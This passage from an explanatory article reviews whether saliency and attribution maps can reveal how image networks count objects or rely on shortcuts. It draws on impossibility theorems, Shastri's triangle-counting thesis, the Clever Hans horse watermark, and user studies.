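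| Four 3 × 3 squares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with one row shaved off one square | 4 | 3.67 | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |
| The same, with a hole in the centre of one square | 4 | 3.89 | 3 | 3.89 | 4 |
| Two 6 × 6 squares | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Twelve 3 × 3 squares | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Integrated gradients uses only the gradients at faded copies of one image. Two counting rules that behave alike at and around those copies get the same map, however much they differ on other images. Whether a network will generalise depends on how it behaves on those other images, so the map alone can't show it.

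### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) showed that attributions can fail to beat random guessing even at predicting how a model responds to small changes to the image they explain.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for the sum of two functions are the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich set of possible models. Roughly, the set must include models that behave differently near the image and make up for the difference elsewhere, with enough room between the image and the baseline to do so. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

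A single pixel is enough to show why this matters. Suppose the pixel has brightness 1, the baseline is 0, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1. These functions of the brightness *v* all fit:

| Function | Attribution | Output when the pixel dims to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | 1 | 0.9 |
| min(1, 2*v*) | 1 | 1 |
| min(2*v*, 3 − 2*v*) | 1 | 1.2 |

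Depending on the rule, dimming the pixel lowers the output, raises it or leaves it unchanged, but the attribution is the same in each case. If the output is a sum of such terms, one for each pixel, the example extends to a whole image by linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their result for a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as that dimming a certain pixel lowers the count or that dimming it raises the count. Suppose the user has a procedure that detects the lowering with a probability of at least 90% in every model where it occurs. The theorem implies that for some models where it doesn't occur, the procedure will still report it at least 90% of the time, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and to recourse, which means working out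 how to change an input to get a different output.

This worst-case result shows that the set contains misleading models, but training might rarely produce them. If researchers could show that trained counters always respond smoothly and steadily to brightness, the third function in the table would no longer be a plausible alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions did little better than chance in experiments on image data, so the problem isn't confined to contrived functions.

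The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or guided backpropagation, because neither is complete. By definition, a plain gradient measures the effect of a very small change in brightness. Methods that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. An experimenter can dim a pixel and run the network to see whether the count falls, or erase the squares one at a time to see whether each adds one to the count. Such tests would have distinguished all three functions in the table after a single run each.

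Questions about many images need sampling. Suppose the claim is that the network still answers 4 when the squares are in other places. If it fails on a fraction *q* of all arrangements, the probability that *n* random arrangements contain no failure is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

A network that fails on 1% of arrangements would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the network fails on fewer than 1% of arrangements. But this evidence covers only the kind of image the experimenter sampled, and no number of arrangements of four 3 × 3 squares would distinguish rules A, B, C and D.

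The number of runs can also become unmanageable. Trying every black-and-white version of one 3 × 3 square takes 2⁹ = 512 runs, but doing the same for all four squares together takes 2³⁶, or nearly 69 billion. Experimenters have to decide which differences matter, which is easier when they have named the rival rules. For example, a single image of two large squares is enough to tell rules A and B apart.

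### Knowing something about the function beforehand

A map is more useful to someone who already knows what kind of function the network computes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the functions that a user considers possible and that give the observed output for one image. They then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels, so eliminating a few functions isn't enough on its own.

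The gradient at one point is provably informative if the function is known to be linear with bounded coefficients, because the output and gradient then determine the function completely. The gradient is not informative if the function could be any bounded differentiable function, because even a function that stays within a tiny distance of a straight line can have small, steep wiggles that give it almost any gradient at a particular point. The gradient is also informative if the user knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small.

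Günther and colleagues analyse tabular data and the gradient at a single point, so their proofs don't automatically apply to integrated gradients on images, but their framework still clarifies the example of the squares. Rule A's map eliminates rule B, but not C or D. Someone who already knows that the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with the same weight everywhere, can conclude from the map that the rule is A. But that knowledge already excludes the other three rules, and nobody has it about a deep network trained on counts.

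Equal predictions don't guarantee equal maps either. Rules A and B give the same count but different maps for every image of separate 3 × 3 squares. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types often had quite different attributions despite equivalent predictions, based on 93,510 comparisons covering decision trees, linear models and neural networks. An unexpected map is therefore weak evidence that a network counts badly.

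### Area, brightness and outline

Since a map can't separate these rules, experimenters who study number usually separate them with the images. In a black-and-white image, average brightness is just the white area divided by the size of the image, so both cues are the same. Outline length is a further cue, and the geometry makes it hard to remove them together. For *n* equal circles of radius *r*,

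total area = π*r*²*n*

total outline = 2π*r**n*

If the radius is fixed, the circles' total area and total outline length are both proportional to their number, *n*. An experimenter can shrink the circles as *n* grows to keep the total area constant, but the total outline then grows with √*n*, so it doubles from 4 circles to 16. If the experimenter keeps the total outline constant instead, the total area shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. An image with 16 circles then has a quarter of the white area of an image with 4, and a network could learn that darker images contain more circles.

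If the circles within each image are equal in size, total area and total circumference cannot both stay constant as the number of circles varies. A test can still rule out both cues by including some images with constant total area and others with constant total circumference. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does this with separate conditions for constant circle size, constant total area and constant total circumference, and repeats some of them with outlined circles. No rule based on area or circumference alone gives the right answer in all these conditions.

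*NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, has a condition where the objects in every image together cover 250,000 pixels. A version of rule A set for objects of 50 × 50 pixels would give 100 for every image in this condition, whether the image contained 10 objects or 200. Another condition fixes the object size at 50 × 50 pixels and holds the perimeter of the region that encloses the objects roughly constant, so the spread of the objects doesn't indicate how many there are, though images with more objects look more crowded.

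### Shastri's triangles

In *Counting with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Shastri (2021) encountered the brightness cue while building a series of datasets. Shastri studied what a small network learns when its only task is to count white shapes on a black background, and judged this largely from activation maps.

The network is a count classifier with three convolutional layers. The last one has 64 filters, and the network averages each filter's responses over the whole image, a step known as global average pooling. The final layer takes weighted sums of the 64 averages to score each possible count. Shastri inspected the accuracy, the average brightness for each count and the activation maps of the last 64 filters, then used what he found to design the next dataset:

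| Dataset | Images | Does brightness give away the count? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 small dots | 5,000 | Yes | 49.13% |
| Circles and diamonds filling a 3 × 3 grid; count the circles | 512 | Yes | 24.05% |
| Triangles on a 3 × 3 grid with some empty places; count the upright ones | 19,682 | Partly | 99.88% |
| Triangles filling a 3 × 3 grid | 420 | No | 29.69% |
| Triangles filling a 4 × 4, 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 grid | Not stated | No | 100% each |
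| 64 scattered triangles pointing up or down | 325,000 | No | 99.99% |
| 64 scattered triangles pointing in four directions | 325,000 | No | 99.86% |

The dots were the simplest case, because more dots meant more white pixels. Shastri then put diamonds in the places without circles, but couldn't give the two shapes exactly the same area, so brightness still changed with the number of circles. He switched to triangles, because turning a triangle upside down doesn't change its area.

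On the first triangle grid, each place held an upright triangle, an inverted one or nothing. Images with more upright triangles also had more triangles in total, so brightness again tracked the count. But brightness depends only on how many triangles there are, not which way they point. The images covered every possible arrangement except the blank one, and the best guess from brightness alone would be right for only about 31% of them. The network's accuracy was 99.88%, so it must have used orientation.

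The table also gives little evidence that the networks succeeded because of brightness. Brightness predicted the count for dots and for circles and diamonds, where accuracy was poor, but not for the larger full grids, where accuracy was perfect. Shastri suggested that the remaining difference in brightness was hurting the network's performance on circles and diamonds, but a cue that predicts the count should make the task easier.

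The amount of data is a better explanation. The two datasets with the lowest accuracy have 512 and 420 images, and only 60% of those were used for training. Shastri himself cites the shortage of images for the full 3 × 3 grid.

### Clear shapes in a network that doesn't count

In the activation maps for circles and diamonds, the filters picked out both shapes, and some marked their edges. Shastri concluded that the network could identify the objects but not determine which ones to count.

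The scores suggest that the network answered "four" for every test image of circles and diamonds. Shastri set aside 30% of the images for each count as a test set. For the 512 arrangements of circles and diamonds, rounding up gives 158 test images, of which 38 contain four circles. A network that always answered "four" would be right for 38 of the 158 images (24.05%), within one of the correct count for 64.56%, and within two for 87.97%. The thesis reports exactly these three figures.

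Shastri also tested a version in which each shape was shifted slightly from its place in the grid, and obtained the same three figures. He took this as evidence that the network ignored position. If the network gave every image the same answer, it ignored the shapes as well. The result for the full 3 × 3 grid of triangles is also consistent with a single answer, since always answering "four" would be right for 38 of 128 test images, or 29.69%.

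Clear outlines of circles and diamonds therefore very likely appeared in the filters of a network that always gave the same answer. Even random filters respond to edges, and the final layer can give those responses no useful weight.

The later activation maps are more persuasive. As the triangle grids grew, more filters responded to only one orientation. With four orientations, some filters picked out the upright triangles, and others responded to the remaining three orientations as a group. The labels contained only a number, so the network learned to distinguish upright triangles from training on counts alone. This is good evidence that the last convolutional layer separates upright triangles from the rest, at least in images like these. The separation may not hold in other kinds of images. In a network trained to count, *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* found far fewer number-selective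 units when the test images came from outside the training distribution, and the units' usual response patterns disappeared.

### Replacing the average with the maximum

To test how the network combines its filters' responses, Shastri also replaced global average pooling with global max pooling, which passes on only the strongest response of each filter, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. On scattered triangles pointing up or down, accuracy fell from 99.99% to 26.33%. The network's answer was off by at most one for 53.02% of the images.

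A filter's average response grows with the number of triangles that excite it, but its maximum can be the same for one triangle as for fifty. The drop therefore suggests that the original network counted by adding up responses across the image. The max-pooling network still did far better than chance, which is about 1.5% with 65 possible counts. Perhaps the strongest response tends to rise slightly with more triangles, because it is more likely that one of them matches the filter unusually well.

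Max pooling also changed the filters. About half showed no response to the example image, and most of the others responded only weakly. The experiment therefore compares two different networks and doesn't isolate one step in a single network. It also doesn't identify what the original network was adding up, because rules A and B both depend on sums over the image and would fail if only the maximum were kept.

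The architecture narrows down the possible counting rules a little. Given the layer sizes, each position in the last convolutional layer can respond only to a window of 18 × 18 pixels. The triangles are about 22 pixels wide, so no single response can depend on a complete triangle. The network has to add up evidence from parts, such as corners, stretches of edge or patches of interior.

The final layer can easily turn such a sum into a count. Let *s* be the total response to upright triangles, scaled so that one triangle contributes 1. If the layer gives each count *k* the score

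*S*ₖ = 2*ks* − *k*²

then the highest score always belongs to the whole number nearest to *s*, because *S*ₖ equals *s*² − (*s* − *k*)². This would be rule A again, applied to the area of upright triangles and not to the whole white area.

The errors on overlapping triangles are compatible with that rule. In another version of the images with four orientations, up to 20% of the triangles overlapped others. The network's answer was exactly right 86.34% of the time and within one of the correct count 99.92% of the time. Overlap hides a varying amount of area, so an area rule would often be off by a fraction of a triangle, which is sometimes enough to change the rounded count. Shastri likewise attributes the errors to the averaging step. But overlap also hides edges and corners, so other rules could make similar mistakes.

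### Rules the activation maps could not separate

All the triangles in a dataset were the same size, and every test image came from the same dataset as the training images. Several rules would therefore have scored almost perfectly. The network could have measured the total area of the upright triangles or the total length of their outlines, or counted their upper tips. In the scattered datasets, where every image contained 64 triangles, it could also have counted the other triangles and subtracted that number from 64.

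Two new images would separate these rules. Start with 10 upright triangles and 54 others. In one edit, double the width and height of one upright triangle, which multiplies its area by 4 and its outline by 2. In another, delete the 54 others:

| Rule | Original image | One upright triangle doubled | Only the 10 upright triangles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area of upright triangles | 10 | 13 | 10 |
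| Total outline of upright triangles | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Upper tips of upright triangles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 64 minus the other triangles | 10 | 10 | 64 |

The activation maps fit all four rules. Filters that respond to whole upright triangles could be used to measure area, or they could be a by-product of detecting edges or tips. Filters that group the other orientations together are what the subtraction rule requires.

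A saliency map of the output could at least have revealed the subtraction rule, which gives a black image a count of 64. Integrated gradients from black would therefore assign a total of −1 to each of the other triangles and zero to the upright ones, whereas the other three rules put positive attribution on the upright triangles. The area and tips rules might differ in where the attribution falls, but an odd pattern can come from a rule that handles objects of any size, as rule B's corner dots show.

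Shastri concludes that a simple network can learn to count. The results support this for up to 64 triangles of one size, in images that always contain 64 triangles. He leaves images with triangles of different sizes to future work.

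## Whether maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

An experimenter can design images to test which of two counting rules a network uses only after thinking of both rules. One argument for saliency maps is that they can draw attention to a cue nobody had considered. The best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's copyright notice.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of statistics and takes a weighted sum of them. The two models scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network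 and 80.5% for the older model.

For one photograph of a horse, the network's map centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in a corner with a copyright notice. The team then found similar notices on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without spotting them.

The team confirmed the finding by editing photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse after they removed the notice, and its output changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car. Removing the notice made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

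Psychologists call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to his trainer's body language, which unintentionally gave away the answers.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Studying thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to group them. They compute an LRP map for every image of a class and shrink all the maps to the same small size. Software then links similar maps and searches for groups with many links inside them and few links to maps outside.

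The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links between maps. If the maps fall into *k* completely separate groups, exactly *k* eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the first *k* are small but not all zero, and a jump after them suggests the number of groups. With eigenvalues of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.41, for example, there are probably four groups. A person then looks at typical maps from each group and works out what they have in common.

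The analysis divided the maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the maps centred on a horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, they centred on the copyright notice, one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The team already knew about the notice from individual maps, but the analysis also revealed a shortcut they had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the team changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

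These are real discoveries that test accuracy would not have revealed. In both cases the cue was visible, stayed near the edge of the picture and was obviously not part of the object. The team also changed the cue and measured the effect, so the maps are not their only evidence.

### The same watermark in three kinds of training

A map that highlights a watermark is evidence of a shortcut only if it would look different for a network that had not learned the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, a preprint, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets:

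- In the informative set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- In the uninformative set, it appeared on half of each.
- In the third set, there was no watermark.

They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of image. Each figure below is an AUROC averaged over 25 training runs. The AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so 0.5 is chance.

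| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The drop from 0.923 to 0.790 shows that the first group of networks had learned the shortcut. The second group performed about equally well on all three tests, so it had not learned the shortcut.

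Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients). Ignoring signs, they divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio equals a coverage score divided by the area's share of the image.

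The ratio was around 2 when the watermark was visible and around 1 when it was not, whichever training set the network had used. Across all the networks, the watermark's visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (*R*²), depending on the method. For a simple edge filter that used no network, it explained 39%. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

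The watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without any watermarks, so someone using the maps to look for a shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned it.

The maps may still have been right about influence. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.898 on clean images, 0.871 when half the images had a watermark and 0.847 when the watermarks were mostly on dogs. So the watermark probably affected their output, perhaps by making images look slightly more like cats. A map can correctly highlight something that affects a network's output even if the network never learned to rely on it.

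Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the pixels' contributions, which may also have hidden a difference between networks. Suppose a watermark's pixels contribute +4 and −1 to the "dog" score in one network, and +2.5 and −2.5 in another. The absolute values total 5 in both, but the signed totals are 3 and 0. A network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs should have a positive signed total for "dog". The study also used a single type of network with each method's default settings, and none of its tasks involved counting.

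Another experiment supports their view that the image itself dominates the maps. They repeated the study with dark pixels coded as 1 and bright pixels as 0. This made little difference to the networks' accuracy but, as with cell masks, reversed some of the maps. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was visible than when it was not. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more.

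The finding weakens one step of the horse example but not its conclusion. The map might have highlighted the copyright notice even if the classifier had not used it. The neural network's map didn't highlight the notice in the same photograph, which is some evidence that the maps reflected the models, although the team used different LRP rules for the two models. Pasting the notice onto a car gives much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on it.

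### Cues that help without giving the answer away

A network can also predict better by using a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps to remove noise from another input that does.

Suppose a 10 × 10 pixel image contains *N* squares of 3 × 3 pixels, each 1 unit brighter than its surroundings. A uniform glow adds *g* to every pixel, and *g* varies from image to image independently of *N*. The total brightness is then

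*T* = 9*N* + 100*g*

If no square ever covers the top left corner, the brightness *c* of that corner is equal to *g*, and a counter can use it to remove the glow:

*N* = (*T* − 100*c*) / 9

The corner pixel depends only on the glow, so it is useless for guessing the count. Yet the derivative of the output is (1 − 100)/9 = −11 with respect to the corner and 1/9 with respect to every other pixel, so the corner is 99 times as bright as any other pixel in a plain gradient map.

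The rule is correct at any level of glow, and a counter that ignored the corner would be worse, although an examiner might well take its use of the corner for a shortcut. The rule's weakness is that it assumes every square covers 9 pixels, and the map gives no sign of this assumption.

Erasing the corner doesn't show whether it is a shortcut or a suppressor either. If *g* is 0.1, setting the corner to black raises the count by 1.1, so the test correctly shows that the corner influences the count. Clark and colleagues note that faithfulness tests of this kind favour maps that highlight suppressors. A shortcut predicts the count by itself, so an examiner can tell the two apart by measuring the corner in each training image and checking whether it correlates with the label.

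### When the examiner knows what to look for

A shortcut is easier to find on a map if you already have it in mind. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put pictures of birds on a sky background and dogs on a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

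They made maps with 15 methods and compared them with a mask covering only the background. Their measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Most of the methods could therefore show this shortcut to someone who was checking the background.

The maps were less useful for other faults. When the team mislabelled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

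They also computed maps for small pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders (rank correlation 0.001) but looked fairly similar (structural similarity 0.70), even though the digit network had no classes for clothing. A normal-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar images.

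Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished known shortcuts from unknown ones. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task they linked one class to an artificial cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes switched the network's prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

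These are the similarity scores for hand X-rays with the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag visible, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
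| Network relying on the tag, against the normal network, no tag visible | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The scores in the top row are fairly high, so an examiner who suspects the tag and chooses images that contain it will probably see it on the map. But the normal network's scores are almost as high, and for dog breeds its gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that relied on it (0.76 against 0.71). These false alarms fit what Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

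The bottom row represents an examiner who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. The study concludes that the maps would not reveal the problem. The scores only partly support this, because values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity on the team's own scale, so for three of the methods the two networks' maps did differ. The stronger reason to accept the conclusion is that an examiner usually has no normal network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

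The attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the examiner knew what to look for. A blur covers a large area and has no outline of its own.

### What people conclude from the maps

Both studies also asked people to judge networks using the maps. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend each network for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

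With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, participants gave a median rating of 4 to a normal network and 2 to one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, they gave both a median of 3. Most participants said the maps for the network that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended that network. They rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

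The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Some people saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. There were also two alternatives to maps. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

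| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, uninformed | Shortcut network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Shortcut network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The maps had some effect, since the shortcut network's median was 3 with them, one point lower than without. But a median of 3 is not a rejection, and it was no lower for people who knew about possible shortcuts. Only the informed group with TCAV scores rejected the network, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept first.

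In the horse example, the researchers found a shortcut that nobody had told them about. They were specialists, had images that contained the cue, and followed up by editing images. The user studies show that ordinary users don't reliably find such shortcuts.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, tried to flag suspicious maps without anyone naming a shortcut in advance. For each class, they trained a second, simpler model to predict whether the original classifier would get an image right. They used that model to weight the classifier's activation maps, producing a map of the features the second model treated as reliable. If this map differed too much from the classifier's Grad-CAM map, the software flagged the image for a person to check.

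The examples are convincing. The classifier seems to have recognised tennis racquets by the court, trains by the rails and boatmen by the water. Some of the images the software retrieved for "train" had no visible train. The software is a sensible way to reduce the number of maps a person has to look at.

However, the software flagged roughly 35% to 40% of each test set, and Dammu and Shah leave it to future work to determine how many of the flagged images involve real shortcuts. They also point out that the second model needs examples in which the shortcut causes mistakes. If the shortcut works on nearly every image, the second model may treat it as a reliable feature. A network that learned to count equal-sized cells by their area would have this kind of shortcut, because it would seldom cause an error until the cells changed size.

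The choice of saliency method may matter as well. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes new tests of faithfulness and tries them on a model with a known shortcut. A variant of integrated gradients did better than the ordinary version both on these tests and at showing the shortcut. Such tests can help an examiner choose a method, but in this experiment too the researchers knew which shortcut to look for.

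### Whether better maps go with better generalisation

If a well-placed map were a sign that a network will generalise, training a network to produce better maps might help it with unfamiliar data. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports such a result for a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. The model's training included a reward based on the alignment of its saliency maps. It then did better than the original model on images with added noise and on questions about medical images, which were very different from its training data. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better maps from that of the extra training.

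*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests methods that push a network's attributions towards regions an expert has marked as important. These methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but how far the attributions moved towards the marked regions did not correspond strongly to how well the networks generalised. The team suggests that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

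Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps can be used to flag individual errors. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested each model on 303,768 decisions about X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest, again dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image.

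They then checked how well this ratio separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones, and compared it with the network's own confidence. A score of 0.5 is chance:

| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps did not help at the first two sites. They helped somewhat in Hanoi, but confidence was still better there. Much of the improvement in Hanoi came from differences in which diseases the network reported and how often it was wrong about each. For the transformer, the ratio was close to chance at every site.

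Adding the ratio to a confidence-based error detector didn't help either. When the team fitted the detector at the training hospital, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi the addition made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023. Among findings of equal confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

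Some results are more favourable to maps. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detectors with labels from Stanford, adding the ratio improved detection of missed diseases by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. The maps also changed between hospitals, so they might help show that the images have changed. But refitting requires correct labels from the new hospital, and someone who has those can measure the network's accuracy directly.

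The chest is a large area, so a map can fall inside it and still miss the disease. A cell-counting network's map with a high coverage score on individual cells would be more specific. But the result changed direction between hospitals, so a better-placed map may not mean a more reliable answer.

### Shortcuts in a counting network

Maps are most likely to expose a counting shortcut when it is visible and lies away from the objects. Suppose each image in *Synthetic cells* had its plate column, which determines the count, printed in a corner. A network could learn to read the column number and ignore the cells. Its maps would probably be bright in that corner, and covering the number would confirm the shortcut. Maps from Aich and Stavness's car counter have already raised a similar suspicion, because they showed bright patches on a train and a painted wall.

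Grouping the maps could help to find such cues. But cells can be anywhere in an image, unlike a copyright notice, which stays near the edge of the photograph, so whole maps might group by how the cells are arranged. A researcher could instead cut out the part of the map around each cell and group those pieces. This might show, for example, that the network treats touching cells differently from separate ones.

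Total area is a harder shortcut to expose with a saliency map because the pixels that make up the area are the objects themselves. Counted objects usually stand out from the background, so the map will probably highlight them whether the network counts well or badly. For white squares, the area rule even had a more natural-looking map than the better rule.

Density, meaning how crowded the objects are, has no particular location either, because it depends on the objects and the gaps between them over a whole region. Overall brightness also has no particular location, and Clark and colleagues studied it as a shortcut. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half the animal pictures and brightening half the vehicle pictures. The networks scored 0.968 on images with the same brightness pattern but 0.643 when brightness was unrelated to the class.

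Because no region of an image could represent brightness, the team coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of attribution that went to lightness. For every method except deconvolution, this share was higher for brighter images and lower for darker ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. With deconvolution, the share was larger in both darkened and brightened images, but only when brightness had been informative in training.

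The same design would work for counting. Researchers could train some networks on cells of equal size, so that area predicts the count, and others on images where area and number are unrelated. They could then compare the two groups' signed attributions on each cell and test both groups on cells half the usual size. If only the first group miscounted the small cells, but both groups had similar maps for cells of the usual size, the maps would have failed to reveal the shortcut.

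## Testing the network on unfamiliar objects and arrangements

Halving the size of the cells is only one way to make test images unfamiliar. A claim that a network counts in general needs a set of images for each kind of change:

| What changes | Example | A rule that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Triangles after training on circles | Adding up curved edges |
| Object size | Cells at half their usual width | Dividing the total area by a fixed area per cell |
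| Total area | The same white area for every number | Measuring the white area |
| Spacing | The same dots packed into a quarter of the space | Measuring how far the group extends |
| Brightness | Grey letters after white ones | Adding up pixel values |
| Background | Gravel behind a plant instead of smooth soil | Adding up every edge in the image |
| Range of numbers | 150 cells after training on 1 to 100 | Any rule with a ceiling |

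*A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) tests networks on unfamiliar images. One set varies the size of small squares beyond what the networks encountered in training, and another varies the radius of the region that contains the squares. Some properties can't change alone, however. For example, shrinking the objects also reduces their total area, unless their number rises.

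### Making number independent of size and spacing

Suppose an experimenter draws 8, 16 or 32 equal dots. One set of images keeps the size of each dot constant, and another keeps the total area constant. These are the areas in pixels:

| Dots | Equal dot size: each dot | Equal dot size: total | Equal total area: each dot | Equal total area: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 200 | 1,600 |
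| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 100 | 3,200 | 50 | 1,600 |

A network that divides the total dot area by 100 is always right when each dot covers 100 pixels, but it answers 16 for every image with a total dot area of 1,600 pixels. A network that divides 1,600 by the area of a single dot is always right when the total area is 1,600 pixels, even though it measures only one dot, but it answers 16 whenever each dot covers 100 pixels. Testing on both sets of images would reveal either rule.

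No single set can remove both cues. The total area *T* is the number of dots *N* times their average area *a*, so log *T* = log *a* + log *N*, and therefore

cov(log *T*, log *N*) = cov(log *a*, log *N*) + var(log *N*)

The variance is positive whenever the number of dots varies, so the two covariances can't both be zero. If number is unrelated to total area, it must be related to dot size.

A common design divides this unavoidable relationship equally between the two cues. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, set out the formulas. They define a quantity called size, *Sz* = *a* × *T*, and vary it independently of number, which gives

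log *T* = ½ log *Sz* + ½ log *N*

log *a* = ½ log *Sz* − ½ log *N*

With *Sz* fixed at 160,000, 8 dots cover about 141 pixels each and 1,131 in total, while 32 dots cover about 71 each and 2,263 in total. When the number of dots quadruples, their total area doubles and the area of each dot halves. Spacing is defined similarly, as the area of the region containing the dots multiplied by that region's area per dot. *A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development* used this design with 8, 11, 16, 23 and 32 dots.

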